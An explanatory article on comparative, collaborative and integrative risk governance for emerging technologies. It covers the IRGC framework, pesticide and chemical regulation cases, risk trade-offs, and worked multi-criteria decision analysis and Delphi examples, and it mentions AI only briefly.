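# Comparative, collaborative and integrative risk governance of emerging technologies, and its application to AI

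## What is risk governance, and why is ordinary risk assessment not enough for a new technology?

Comparative, collaborative and integrative risk governance is an approach to overseeing new technologies whose dangers nobody can yet measure well. Linkov, Trump and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Comparative, collaborative, and integrative risk governance for emerging technologies* for technologies including nanotechnology (engineering materials at scales of billionths of a metre), synthetic biology (designing biological systems that do not exist in nature) and artificial intelligence (AI). They want a society to compare such a technology with whatever it would replace, involve many parties in the judgement, and consider expert opinion and social values alongside measurements.

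The proposal builds on two older practices. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, usually from data on hazard and exposure. Risk governance is broader and covers all the institutions, rules and processes a society uses to frame, assess, judge, manage and communicate about a risk. In *White Paper on Risk Governance*, Renn (2008) counts companies, scientists and civic groups, as well as the state, among those who govern a risk. He thinks this broader view matters most where no single authority can make a binding decision.

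### Hazard, exposure and risk

Suppose a factory uses a cleaning solvent that can damage the liver. This capacity to cause harm is the hazard, and it is the same whether the solvent is in a sealed drum or an open bucket. Exposure is contact between the solvent and someone it can harm. A worker who breathes the vapour for eight hours a day has a high exposure, while a neighbour across the road has none if the vapour stays inside the factory. People also differ in vulnerability, so a dose that one worker tolerates may injure another whose liver is already weak. Risk depends on all three factors and describes how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A severe hazard can therefore pose a small risk if hardly anyone comes into contact with it.

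Renn finds the same three steps in nearly every version of risk assessment. Assessors first identify the hazard and estimate its strength, typically by establishing how the harm grows with the dose. They then assess exposure and vulnerability, which for the solvent means measuring vapour in the workshop and finding out who breathes it and for how long. Finally, they combine the two into an estimate of risk, such as the expected number of liver injuries per thousand workers, with a margin of error. The order can change, since nobody may need a refined estimate of the hazard if the factory can seal the process completely.

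In the next step, risk management, a regulator compares the estimate with the level of risk it considers acceptable. If the estimate is too high, the regulator reduces exposure with ventilation, masks or a legal cap on the concentration in the air. Linkov and colleagues describe this sequence as current practice and credit it with a long record of useful guidance for mature, well-defined technologies.

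Even here the numbers depend on conventions that experts have to agree on beforehand, and Renn lists many of them. Experts must decide what counts as an adverse effect, how to apply animal results to humans, and how to put early deaths, late deaths and chronic illness on one scale. They must also choose a model for low doses, because experiments mostly use high ones. The same experiments support quite different limits depending on whether assessors draw a straight line from the high-dose results down to zero, so that every trace of solvent carries some risk, or assume a threshold below which there is none. Renn does not think these choices discredit an assessment, but he insists that the people who rely on it should know about them.

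Renn lists five methods for estimating the probabilities. Analysts can extrapolate from the past record of an activity, combine the failure rates of a system's parts, or look for statistical links between exposure and harm in a population or an experiment. Where statistics are too thin, they can ask experts for their best estimates or model the possible pathways from a release to a final loss. Renn notes that all five methods rely on experiments or on the past performance of the same or a similar source of risk. A material that left the laboratory last year has almost no such record, unlike a solvent with forty years of factory use, so the experts who estimate its risks must reason from whatever they think resembles it.

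### The IRGC framework, step by step

The best-known attempt to set assessment within a wider process came from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit body that worked in Switzerland from 2003 to 2023. Ortwin Renn led the work on its framework (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, *The International Risk Governance Council*, 2025). The council published the framework as a white paper in 2005. Its revised summary (IRGC, 2017) divides the process into four phases and illustrates them with gene drives, among other cases. A gene drive is a genetic alteration that offspring inherit more often than the usual 50% of the time, so it spreads through a wild population. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

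**Pre-assessment** defines the problem. Participants ask who has a stake, what the inquiry should cover, which laws already apply and whether there are early warning signs. For gene drives, this means setting out the possible benefits (less malaria, fewer invasive species) and asking what rules would govern a release, before any calculations begin. People can disagree early about how to frame the problem, and the frame that prevails determines what assessors measure. In Renn's example of food, consumers may see a risk in every artificial additive, manufacturers may worry about germs that multiply in badly stored food, and environmental groups may object to industrial food as such.

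**Appraisal** has two parts. One is risk assessment, as with the solvent. For gene drives, the main questions are whether engineers can alter only the intended gene, whether they could reverse the change, and whether damage might spread through connected ecosystems. IRGC concedes that assessors may have to work with scenarios at this stage. The other part is concern assessment, a systematic study of what people associate with the hazard, what they fear and what they hope to gain.

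IRGC cites the North Sea herring fishery as evidence that the two halves belong together. The fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were low. When the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. IRGC attributes much of this recovery to combining fish science with attention to the fishermen's concerns. But this is an interpretation of a single case, and the faster response in 1995 may explain much of the difference.

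In **characterisation and evaluation**, the participants use the findings to work out what kind of problem they face (discussed below). They then judge whether the risk is acceptable (no reduction necessary), tolerable (worth running for its benefits, provided that someone reduces it) or intolerable (to be avoided whatever the safeguards). Evidence alone does not determine this judgement. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, some countries suspended or abandoned nuclear power, while others with access to the same facts went on building reactors. The framework already included some comparison, since one of the many questions that IRGC sets for this phase is whether a substitute exists and, if so, how its risks compare.

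**Management** means drawing up options, weighing them against criteria such as effectiveness and cost, choosing measures, carrying them out, monitoring the results and revising the measures. Managers have a much wider scope than assessors. Renn points out that they can change the want that gave rise to the activity, propose another way of meeting it, move the activity elsewhere or make its potential victims less vulnerable. He also notes that in a crisis they may have to act before any assessment exists. For gene drives, IRGC recommends putting rules in place before a release into the open environment and letting regulators adapt them as they learn more.

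All four phases involve communication, stakeholder engagement and attention to the social context. IRGC wants communication to be two-way and honest about uncertainty. It cites the Italian town of L'Aquila as a warning. In 2009, six days before a major earthquake, scientists told officials how uncertain the evidence was, and the officials passed this on to residents as reassurance. IRGC also wants different people to appraise a risk and manage it, so that each group remains objective and accountable, though both should help frame and evaluate the risk.

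### Simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks

IRGC divides risk problems into four kinds, which determine how much of this process a given risk needs. Renn stresses that the kinds describe the state of knowledge about a risk rather than the hazard itself.

Car accidents are IRGC's example of a simple risk. They are frequent, their causes are mostly plain, and few people dispute that seat belts are worth having. A risk is complex when many causes interact and analysts struggle to trace a given harm back to its origin. Large electricity grids are an example. Hospitals depend on the grid, the grid depends on its fuel supply, and a failure in one place can spread to the rest. IRGC thinks research and expert technical work can normally handle complex risks.

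An uncertain risk is one for which data are missing or poor, such as the release of a new organism into the environment before its effects have been fully assessed. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. An ambiguous risk is one on which people disagree about what the evidence means or which values should count. Genetically modified crops in Europe are the standard example. Companies submitted evidence in support of their products, but much of the public distrusted it because of its source. In 2015 a European Union directive allowed member states to ban crops that the Union's food safety authority had authorised. More data may reduce uncertainty, but they would not obviously have ended this dispute.

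IRGC attaches a strategy and a circle of participants to each kind of risk:

| Kind of risk | Strategy | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine regulation | Regulators and industry experts |
| Complex | Decisions based on the best scientific models, with measures robust enough to withstand surprises | The same, plus outside scientists |
| Uncertain | Precaution (avoid irreversible steps) and resilience (prepare to cope and recover) | The same, plus the stakeholders whom the risk affects |
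| Ambiguous | Discussion aimed at mutual understanding and, eventually, reconciliation | The same, plus civil society at large |

Most real risks are a mix of types, and a risk's character can change over time. Ordinary car accidents count as a simple risk, for example, but the risks of automated cars are hard to call simple. IRGC lists hacking, privacy, legal liability and business risks alongside safety, and it expects the decision to depend on when authorities and individuals will regard the cars as safe enough.

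The scheme's weak point is how risks get sorted. IRGC defines the four kinds by description and example, without numerical cut-offs, so somebody has to decide early, often when the least is known, which kind a risk is. That decision also determines who is invited to take part. IRGC recognizes that mistakes in both directions are harmful, since too broad a process for a trivial risk ends in paralysis and too narrow a process for an ambiguous one excludes people whose objections will resurface later.

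### The 2018 diagnosis and proposal

In March 2017 the Society for Risk Analysis, an association of risk researchers, and Ca' Foscari University hosted a forum in Venice on risk policy for "key enabling technologies", a European policy term for technologies such as nanotechnology that many industries use. Igor Linkov, Benjamin Trump and 23 other participants turned the discussion into the 2018 paper. They included Renn and IRGC's Marie-Valentine Florin, which helps to explain why the paper starts from IRGC's framework. The affiliations in a manuscript version, titled *Moving Towards Comparative, Collaborative, and Integrative Risk Governance for Emerging Technologies*, include the US Army Corps of Engineers, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the European Commission, the Dutch public health institute and various universities, but no AI developer.

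Linkov and colleagues see missing data as one of three obstacles to applying conventional risk assessment to a new technology. The method requires numbers on hazard, consequences and exposure, which for new materials are "often limited or unavailable". For example, regulators often know little about the toxicity of a new chemical in a cosmetic or cleaning product. They know even less about how often and how heavily people are exposed to it, since people do not always use products as the makers intended.

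Conventional assessment also assumes that someone can list all the possible consequences. Linkov and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for synthetic biology or AI, because both become entangled with complex biological, ecological or social systems in which one effect may set off others. Familiar technologies present this difficulty too. Renn had already observed that one could in theory connect an infinite number of bad outcomes with almost any substance or activity, so assessors always have to select. But past accidents with a familiar technology have at least shown them which outcomes to include, and a new technology has no such record.

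The remaining obstacle is the way government divides up its work, which better data would not change. Linkov and colleagues note briefly that an innovation often cuts across several policy areas whose officials are used to working separately. They give no example, but IRGC's example of gene drives would probably fit, since a release of altered mosquitoes could concern health ministries, conservation agencies and biotechnology regulators at once.

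Linkov and colleagues propose an approach with three parts. The comparative part weighs a technology's risks, benefits and costs against those of feasible alternatives, including the conventional product it would displace and safer designs of the technology itself, instead of asking whether its risk falls below an absolute limit. Because they think no single actor can cope alone, the collaborative part brings policymakers, regulators, developers, workers, experts and representatives of society into a continuing dialogue that produces guidelines, either as binding law or as voluntary codes. The integrative part combines laboratory results with expert judgement and stakeholders' values, so that a decision need not wait for complete measurements. Linkov and colleagues add that the participants should keep monitoring the technology and revise their early judgements as evidence comes in.

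The paper is a short perspective piece and reports no test of its approach. It does not take any technology through the whole procedure or compare the resulting decisions with those made conventionally. Its support consists of earlier studies cited for particular elements. The paper calls the approach "complementary" to risk assessment and claims value for it at least in the early stages of development, while the numbers are still incomplete. It predicts that governments will improve the conventional assessment step by step as better numbers arrive.

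Linkov and colleagues mention AI twice in their paper, in the abstract's list of highly uncertain technologies and in the passage on cascading effects. They name no AI system and work through no AI case. Most of their examples come from materials, chemicals and engineered organisms, where exposure usually means physical contact and the conventional alternative is often a product already on sale. Linkov and colleagues do not say what would count as exposure to a chatbot, or what a chatbot replaces.

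## What does it mean to judge a technology by comparison?

Linkov and colleagues propose comparing a new technology with the conventional one it would replace. A new solvent or coating usually replaces something in particular, but it is hard to say what a chatbot replaces. Assessors take one application of the new technology at a time and review its risks beside those of its conventional rival, then the economic, health and social effects of switching. They also spell out the trade-offs, meaning the risks people would accept to avoid others or to gain something. The review should also cover public perception, the cost of developing the technology further, and the product's whole life, from its first production by laboratory workers to its disposal.

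Because the comparison concerns an application, the same technology can pass in one use and fail in another. Silver nanoparticles kill bacteria, so a manufacturer might put them in wound dressings or in socks. *Why a Prevention-Based Approach to Managing the Risk of Engineered Nanomaterials Makes Sense*, a set of slides by Hilary Godwin from about 2010, describes them as a modest risk to workers and consumers but possibly a serious one to aquatic life. A hospital might accept that risk to reduce wound infections. For socks, the alternative is just to wash ordinary ones, so the same risk seems not worth taking.

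Safer versions of the new product also count as alternatives. Zinc oxide nanoparticles, a sunscreen ingredient, are extremely toxic to the embryos of oysters and zebrafish. In water, they do harm mainly by dissolving and releasing zinc. Godwin lists adding iron to the particles as a remedy, because it makes them dissolve more slowly. An assessor would therefore compare the new sunscreen with both a conventional one and one containing the modified particles. Sometimes the safer version is only a proposal. In *Safety-by-design and engineered nanomaterials* (2023), Trump, Antunes and colleagues were still calling for this kind of design to move from theory to practice.

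### Absolute and comparative tests

*Nano Risk Governance* (Linkov et al., 2009) explains that conventional risk assessment leads to an absolute test, in which exposure must stay below a safety benchmark. In a comparative test, the benchmark is whatever people would use instead of the new product. The strict version requires the new product to be no riskier than that alternative. A looser version allows some extra risk if the extra benefits are worth it, so someone has to weigh the two.

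Suppose a regulator tolerates at most 10 liver injuries a year per 100,000 workers. A solvent now in use causes 40, and its replacement would cause 20. The replacement fails the absolute test because it exceeds the limit, but it passes the comparative test because it would halve the number of injuries. Now suppose the current solvent causes 2 injuries and the replacement would cause 8. The replacement is under the limit, but switching to it would quadruple the injuries.

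US pesticide law forbids "unreasonable" risks and defines them by reference to costs and benefits, which leaves room for comparing a pesticide with its alternatives. But *Principled Prevention* (Malloy, 2014) shows that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interprets the law as a two-stage procedure. The agency first asks whether protective measures can reduce exposure to an acceptable level. If they can, it approves the pesticide without asking whether a safer one exists. It seriously considers benefits, and with them the alternatives, only if the measures fall short.

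EPA treated two pesticides differently because of the available alternatives, although both failed its absolute test for risk. In 2002 it found that many farm and factory tasks involving the insecticide chlorpyrifos carried risks well above its acceptable levels, even with every feasible protection. It kept chlorpyrifos on the market because the benefits for certain crops were large. Carbofuran also exceeded the levels, but for some of its uses growers had other pesticides or methods that worked about as well at a similar cost. Malloy reports that the excess risk was enough to prevent registration for those uses.

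Malloy notes that EPA approved the pesticide methyl iodide without considering alternatives. Farmers inject this gas into the soil to kill pests before planting strawberries or tomatoes. In 2007, EPA identified nasal tumours, harm to developing children and nerve damage as its main concerns, and calculated that unprotected workers and neighbours would breathe in too much of the gas. It then required respirators and buffer zones around the fields, judged that these reduced exposure sufficiently, and approved the product. It is therefore uncertain whether methyl iodide would have failed a comparison with alternatives.

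California had a stricter rule, which required its pesticide regulator to consider whether safe and effective alternatives were available. The regulator approved methyl iodide in 2010. *Risk and Decision* (Froines, Kegley, Malloy and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the approval and concluded that the regulator had failed in this duty, according to a summary by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network, *State pesticide approval process flawed, report finds*. The manufacturer withdrew the product in March 2012, citing economic reasons. According to UCLA Health's *Pesticide regulation in California is flawed, UCLA report says*, a judge was about to rule that the approval had broken state law.

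For new industrial chemicals, comparison was rarer still. Malloy describes a 90-day review in which EPA dropped about 80% of submissions by day 20 without regulatory action. Only 3–5% reached the stage at which staff looked at substitutes. The agency counted it in a new chemical's favor if it was a safer substitute for an old one. Congress amended the law in 2016, and Linkov and colleagues list the availability of substitutes among the considerations under the amended law.

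Some who favour comparison would still keep limits. In *Risk associated with engineered nanomaterials*, Trump, Hristozov and colleagues (2018) recommend comparison with conventional products as one option when there isn't enough data to set a safe limit for a nanomaterial. They think the choice of test should depend on the user's needs and legal duties.

### Prevention and precaution

Malloy would have regulators start with the alternatives, an approach he calls prevention-based regulation. He criticizes conventional regulators for taking the use of a hazardous chemical for granted. In an electroplating shop where workers breathe toxic chromium, they would set an exposure limit that the shop can meet with ventilation. Malloy would first ask whether the shop could use a safer chemical or process. If it cannot, it may still be able to use less of the chemical or make the process less dangerous,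 for example by running it well below the temperature at which a chemical catches fire. Malloy, Trump and Linkov, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, extended the argument to new materials in *Risk-based and prevention-based governance for emerging materials* (2016).

This approach uses a method called alternatives analysis. Analysts choose criteria, such as health, environmental damage, performance and cost, and decide how to measure each. They list the options that could serve the same purpose, collect data on them and usually set out the results in a table. Choosing an option then requires a way of weighing the criteria against one another.

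Godwin uses antibacterial soap to show how comparison changes an assessment. Early reports suggested that the ingredient triclosan might harm the environment. A risk assessor would respond by measuring the hazard and exposure more completely. An alternatives assessor would ask whether something safer does the same job, and plain soap is the obvious candidate for hand washing. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration removed triclosan from consumer hand soaps because manufacturers had not shown that it was safe for long-term daily use or worked better than soap and water. The alternatives assessor's shortcut is attractive because testing is slow and expensive. By Godwin's figures, fewer than 2,500 of some 50,000 chemicals registered for commercial use in the United States had undergone toxicity testing, and an animal study cost $2–4 million and took more than three years.

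Prevention in Malloy's sense is easy to confuse with the precautionary principle, partly because "preventive" has more than one meaning. In *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, Wang (2025) uses the word for quantifying a known risk, weighing it against the benefits and then controlling it, which is close to what Malloy opposes. Wang's precautionary approach also covers risks that nobody can yet quantify. It reverses the burden of proof, so developers must make the case for safety, and it requires restrictions to be proportionate to the risk. A chapter from the European Environment Agency likewise reserves precaution mainly for cases where ignorance is large relative to knowledge, as with emerging technologies.

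Precaution is therefore a rule for acting on incomplete evidence of harm, while prevention-based regulation applies equally well when the evidence is complete. Lead is known to be toxic, for example, so the question is whether a solder of silver, tin and copper is a better choice. Prevention-based decisions also depend on having an alternative, whereas a regulator can invoke precaution against a product without naming one. The two approaches can conflict. Suppose a coating with poorly understood effects could replace a known carcinogen. A regulator who applied precaution only to the coating would leave the carcinogen in use. Wang's version of precaution might avoid this, since it requires proportion and does not aim at zero risk.

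Malloy acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well prevention works as a legal requirement, because governments have mostly left it to voluntary programmes. He also finds no systematic evidence that prevention is generally cheaper than controlling exposure, and points out that lead-free solder and lithium-ion batteries cost more than the lead-based products they replace. His case for prevention rests mainly on the weaknesses of the conventional system, in which exposure levels deemed safe may not protect people and control equipment may not achieve those levels.

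### Rankings, foreign rules and risk trade-offs

Risk specialists also use the word "comparison" for several other activities, including ranking unlike risks. In *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 EPA managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems, from indoor radon to hazardous waste, separately for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and effects on welfare such as property damage. They relied heavily on their own judgement because they had little data. They found that the agency's priorities matched public concern better than they matched the estimated risks. For instance, hazardous waste sites received much attention although the experts did not rank their risk near the top.

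Such a ranking depends on values as well as expertise, since someone has to decide how a lost wetland compares with a case of asthma. Several American states therefore brought citizens into their own rankings. Around 2001, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more structured method, in which lay people studied summaries of the risks at an imaginary school, ranked the risks alone and then discussed them in groups. These exercises help an authority decide where to direct its attention, but not whether to replace one product with another. The EPA group deliberately left out the benefits of the activities and the cost of controlling them.

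Another kind of comparison is between the rules of different jurisdictions. In 2017, IRGC compared those of the United States and the European Union to test the popular belief that Europe is cautious while America waits for proof of harm. As Morgan and colleagues summarise the results, the two were about equally cautious overall, but each was stricter about particular risks.

On food, Europe was stricter about genetic modification, hormones in beef and antibiotics for livestock. The United States was stricter about mad cow disease, trans fats, unpasteurised cheese and sweets containing small toys that children can choke on. The two had cooperated to align their policies on organic food. Car safety standards differed, but safety outcomes were similar. American regulators set tighter limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and enforced them more vigorously, while European policy encouraged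 diesel because it reduces carbon dioxide emissions.

The two sides were converging on medicines. Both were moving towards giving some patients early access to a needed drug and monitoring the results before allowing wider use, though they still paid for drugs differently. IRGC found no simple contrast in chemicals, where the rules for testing and setting standards differed in many ways and the United States had recently amended its main law.

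IRGC attributed the popular belief to people's tendency to cite the disputes that made the news. It saw the differences as a chance to learn which rules work better, provided that governments collect data and evaluate the results. But such a study compares ways of governing a product, so a regulator can learn much from it without finding out whether the product is better than its alternative.

The closest relative of the comparative approach is the analysis of risk trade-offs, which John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They start from a measure against some danger, the target risk, and look for new dangers that the measure creates, the countervailing risks. They sort the results by whether the harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people:

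| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: one hormone-disrupting ingredient replaces another | Risk transfer: a taller chimney carries smoke from the town to villages downwind |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: washing chicken in chlorine kills salmonella but can leave chlorine by-products | Risk transformation: diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide but may worsen the air beside busy roads |

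The chicken and diesel car examples both come from IRGC's study. European regulators took more precaution against the chlorine by-products and American regulators against the salmonella, so each could claim to be more careful. Graham and Wiener hoped that analysts would look for options that lower both risks, such as a diesel engine with an effective exhaust filter. Linkov and colleagues include trade-offs between risks in their review, but they also count benefits other than lower risk, such as a cheaper or more useful product.

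### Objections and replies

A bad product can look good when compared with a worse one. Froines and colleagues explain that methyl iodide was a substitute for methyl bromide, a fumigant that governments were phasing out because it damages the ozone layer. Methyl iodide had a clear advantage over methyl bromide, but this proved little because growers would soon have to choose between methyl iodide and other ways of controlling soil pests. Linkov and colleagues can reply that they ask for a comparison with all feasible alternatives, which would include those other methods.

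Another reply is to keep an absolute limit as well, so that no product passes merely because its predecessor was terrible. But if the limit were 10 injuries, the regulator in the earlier example would again reject the solvent that causes 20, and workers would go on using the one that causes 40. The limit helps only if the regulator applies it to old products too. A regulator also has to watch total harm, because a fumigant that does half as much harm per field as its predecessor will do more harm overall if farmers use it on three times as many fields.

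The new risk may also fall on different people than the old one did. Almost everyone benefits from the ozone layer, but farmworkers breathe the methyl iodide that evaporates from the soil, and it drifts into nearby communities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Drops Plan to Approve Pesticide*. In animals, large inhaled doses killed fetuses and caused thyroid tumours. An analyst who adds up all the harm could find a net improvement and overlook the added risk to strawberry pickers. This is probably the best argument for keeping absolute limits, because a limit on exposure protects each worker regardless of what other people gain.

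Defenders of comparison can answer that analysts should report results for each group, and that no switch should go ahead until the people who would lose from it are protected or compensated. Linkov and colleagues include workers in the process and identify those who first produce a material as particularly at risk. This makes it harder to ignore the strawberry pickers, but it does not settle how much extra risk they should bear for everyone else's benefit.

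Substitutes can also turn out to be as harmful as what they replace, which specialists call regrettable substitution. Bisphenol A was a common ingredient of hard plastic bottles, can linings and till receipts until many manufacturers dropped it because of evidence that it can mimic hormones. Some switched to bisphenol S, a close chemical relative, and could then label their products "BPA-free". In a 2015 review, Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden found that bisphenol S had hormonal effects similar in strength to those of bisphenol A. Most of the studies used cells in a dish, so the review did not establish how much harm bisphenol S does to people, but it did undermine the assumption that the replacement was safer.

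The mistake is easy to make because scientists had studied bisphenol A for decades and bisphenol S much less, and a lack of evidence can look like safety. Emerging technologies nearly always have this unearned advantage over what they replace. One remedy is to treat missing data as uncertainty, never as zero risk. Another is to judge related chemicals together, as Godwin recommends, by identifying classes with similar characteristics or risks. This might have raised suspicion about bisphenol S before it reached the shops.

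Careful comparison takes time, though, and Malloy concedes that it can require a formidable amount of information. EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had paid too little attention to the dangers of the substitutes. The judges said EPA could not dismiss, "with only cursory study", credible claims that substitutes might cause more deaths. To avoid choosing a bad substitute or losing in court, a regulator may have to compare so thoroughly that the work takes as long as a conventional risk assessment.

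In some cases, however, a comparison does need less information than an absolute estimate. If risk is roughly hazard multiplied by exposure, then

new risk ÷ old risk = (new hazard ÷ old hazard) × (new exposure ÷ old exposure).

When the same workers use two solvents in the same way, the exposures are about equal and the last ratio is close to 1. The assessor then only needs to know which solvent is more toxic, without measuring how much of either the workers breathe. But if the new product changes how people work or who uses it, as new technologies often do, the assessor has to measure exposure too.

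Finally, some technologies don't replace anything, so there is no conventional product to compare them with. One example is solar radiation management, which means reflecting more sunlight away from the Earth to slow global warming. A 2010 IRGC report, described by Morgan and colleagues, insisted that it should not be seen as an alternative to cutting emissions, only as something the world might need in an emergency. The report used diagrams of possible futures in which one country starts to cool the planet on its own, and compared a world that had done the research beforehand with one that had not.

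This is still a comparison, but with a forecast of what would happen without the technology. For solar radiation management, analysts would have to predict how fast the climate will warm, how far governments will cut emissions and whether any of them will act alone. Two analysts who agree on all the technology's known properties could still reach opposite verdicts because they expect different futures without it.

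## How can measurements, expert judgement and values be combined?

After choosing what to compare a new product with, assessors still have to combine very different kinds of findings. For a new ship paint, a toxicologist may have measured the effect on fish, an engineer may have only an educated guess about how long the paint lasts, and people living by the harbour may object to any new chemical in the water. Linkov and colleagues recommend converting criteria such as risk, cost, benefit and social utility into scores and aggregating them. This is a form of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores options on several criteria, weights the criteria and combines the results.

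Linkov and colleagues point to a 1983 framework from the US National Research Council for combining measurements with scientific judgement. They say the United States has followed it in regulating airborne particles, nuclear waste and food safety. MCDA goes further by putting numbers on judgements and values, so that other people can see and challenge them.

### Scores, weights and totals

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide for civil servants, divides the analysis into five steps. Analysts agree on the criteria with experts and stakeholders and then score each option on each criterion. Participants in a workshop review the scores and settle disagreements where they can. They then weight the criteria and total the weighted scores. Finally, they test how much the ranking depends on the numbers they put in.

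The simplest way to get a total is the additive value function:

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a)

Here a is an option, vᵢ(a) is its score on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. To find the total V(a), the analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products.

This invented example compares a new product with the old one it would replace. Each score runs from 0, the worst outcome anyone considers plausible, to 1, the best. A high score for cost therefore means the product is cheap.

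| Criterion | Weight | New product | Old product | Effect on the new product's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.08 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.02 |
| Benefit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Public acceptance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.04 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **0.63** | **0.58** | **+0.05** |

The new product scores higher, 0.63 to 0.58. It is worse for health and less popular, but it does its job so much better that this outweighs both drawbacks.

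Measurements and expert judgement enter this calculation mainly through the scores, and values mainly through the weights. Values also affect the scores, because someone has to decide how to turn a measurement into a score. If the scale for cost is a straight line, every thousand dollars saved counts the same. A firm that needs the first thousand much more than the tenth would want a curve. The UK government's simplified version of the method assumes straight lines, while the full version allows curves.

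Adding up the scores also assumes that people can judge each criterion without knowing how an option did on the others. This fails if, for example, people care a lot about how easily a coating can be removed, but only when it is toxic. According to the guide, a warning sign is that a participant asked for a score says "it depends on" another criterion. The analyst can then redefine the two criteria or merge them.

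The weights are easier to get wrong than the scores. A weight should reflect how much the difference between the bottom and the top of a scale matters, which analysts call a swing weight. The UK government warns against setting weights by importance alone, and gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to the family, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it cannot help them choose and should get a low weight.

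To find the swing weights, participants pick the criterion whose swing matters most and give it 100 points. They then rate the others against it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. In the invented example, health gets 100 points, cost 50, benefit 75 and public acceptance 25, which total 250. Dividing each score by 250 gives the weights in the table.

### How easily does the order change?

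A lead of 0.05 means little without knowing what would reverse it. If the participants move some weight, t, from benefit to health, the new product's total falls by 0.4t, because it scores 0.4 lower on health than on benefit. The old product scores 0.3 higher on health, so its total rises by 0.3t. The lead shrinks to 0.05 − 0.7t and disappears when t is about 0.07. A group that gave health 0.5 and benefit 0.2, which seems only a small difference in values, would prefer the old product by 0.61 to 0.59.

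The scores can be tested in the same way. The new product would also lose if its health score were below 0.375 instead of 0.5. If a toxicologist is unsure whether the right score is 0.5 or 0.3, the answer would decide the outcome, so a further experiment could be worth paying for. The cost scores don't need refining, because the new product would still be ahead if its cost score dropped from 0.6 to 0.4.

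With equal weights, both products score exactly 0.60, so in this example the choice between them depends entirely on the weights. An analyst can also try every possible set of weights. If all sets are equally likely, the new product wins in about 48% of them. Linkov and colleagues cite a 2010 study that applied a method of this kind, stochastic multi-attribute analysis, to processes for making carbon nanotubes.

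The UK government gives a similar illustration with four options and four criteria. Option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. When the analysts raise the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60% and lower the weights of two others, C leads by 83 to 82.5. The other two options are far behind under both sets of weights. This narrows the choice to A and C, so the group can focus on the one trade-off that separates them. It can also stop arguing about any score that doesn't affect the order.

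Under the same guide, British civil servants may use MCDA to cut a long list of options to a short one, but they must choose from the short list by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. That makes sense for a road or a subsidy, where analysts can estimate most effects in money. But for a technology with no record of use, the data for that analysis may not exist.

### The Delphi method

When there are few measurements, most of the scores have to come from experts. If the experts meet in person, a famous or outspoken one may sway the rest. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts answer individually, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Because they answer anonymously, they can disagree with a senior colleague or change their minds without embarrassment.

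Many Delphi studies aim at consensus. A variant called the policy Delphi does not require it, and its purpose is to analyse an issue, not to make the decision. Cummings and Kuzma (2017), in *Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme (SRES)*, drew on a policy Delphi about synthetic biology that had four rounds:

1. Researchers interviewed the experts individually, asking everyone the same open questions.
2. The experts filled in an online survey that the researchers had built from the interviews.
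3. They met at a workshop to imagine ideal ways of governing synthetic biology.
4. They answered a shorter survey about future governance.

The experts first read two-page descriptions of four possible products. One was a bacterium engineered to extract metals from the ground (biomining). Another was cyberplasm, a proposed micro-robot with parts from bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells, which could detect and treat disease or help clean up pollution. The third was a revived passenger pigeon, a North American bird that people hunted to extinction. The fourth was microbes that would supply nitrogen to crops that cannot get it from the air.

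### Rating four products on eight components

Cummings and Kuzma used the second round for their Societal Risk Evaluation Scheme. Thirty-five experts completed the survey, and the analysis covers 34 of them. The experts rated each product from 0 to 9 on eight components, using scales on which a higher number is always worse. The overall score is the average of the eight ratings, so in MCDA terms each component has a weight of one eighth.

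| Component | Biomining | Cyberplasm | Passenger pigeon | Plant microbes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard to human health | 3.63 | 4.06 | 3.60 | 3.06 |
| Hazard to the environment | 5.09 | 3.46 | 5.71 | 4.37 |
| Hazards unmanageable | 4.63 | 5.17 | 6.34 | 5.66 |
| Hazards irreversible | 4.23 | 3.71 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Likely to be on the market within 15 years | 5.34 | 2.37 | 2.77 | 6.37 |
| Lack of benefit to human health | 6.00 | 5.69 | 7.63 | 5.40 |
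| Lack of benefit to the environment | 5.40 | 6.06 | 6.77 | 4.86 |
| Public concern | 3.97 | 5.80 | 5.89 | 5.77 |
| **Average** | **4.79** | **4.54** | **5.44** | **5.03** |

The pigeon came out worst and cyberplasm best. Cummings and Kuzma had predicted the pigeon's place from research finding that people worry most about dangers that seem both unfamiliar and uncontrollable. They had expected biomining, the most familiar and controllable case, to score lowest, but cyberplasm did. They concluded that controllability mattered more than familiarity for the overall scores. This result is partly built into the scoring, because two of the eight components measure whether hazards are manageable and reversible. Without those two, the order of the four products stays the same, but the gap between plant microbes and biomining shrinks from about a quarter of a point to less than a tenth.

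The experts stated how confident they were in each rating, and Cummings and Kuzma turned this into an uncertainty score. For plant microbes, the uncertainty score is more informative than the rating itself. The experts rated the microbes the least hazardous of the four products to human health, at 3.06, but were less sure of this than of their health ratings for the other three. Cummings and Kuzma suggest that a government could respond by funding research on how mammals are exposed to plants treated with the microbes.

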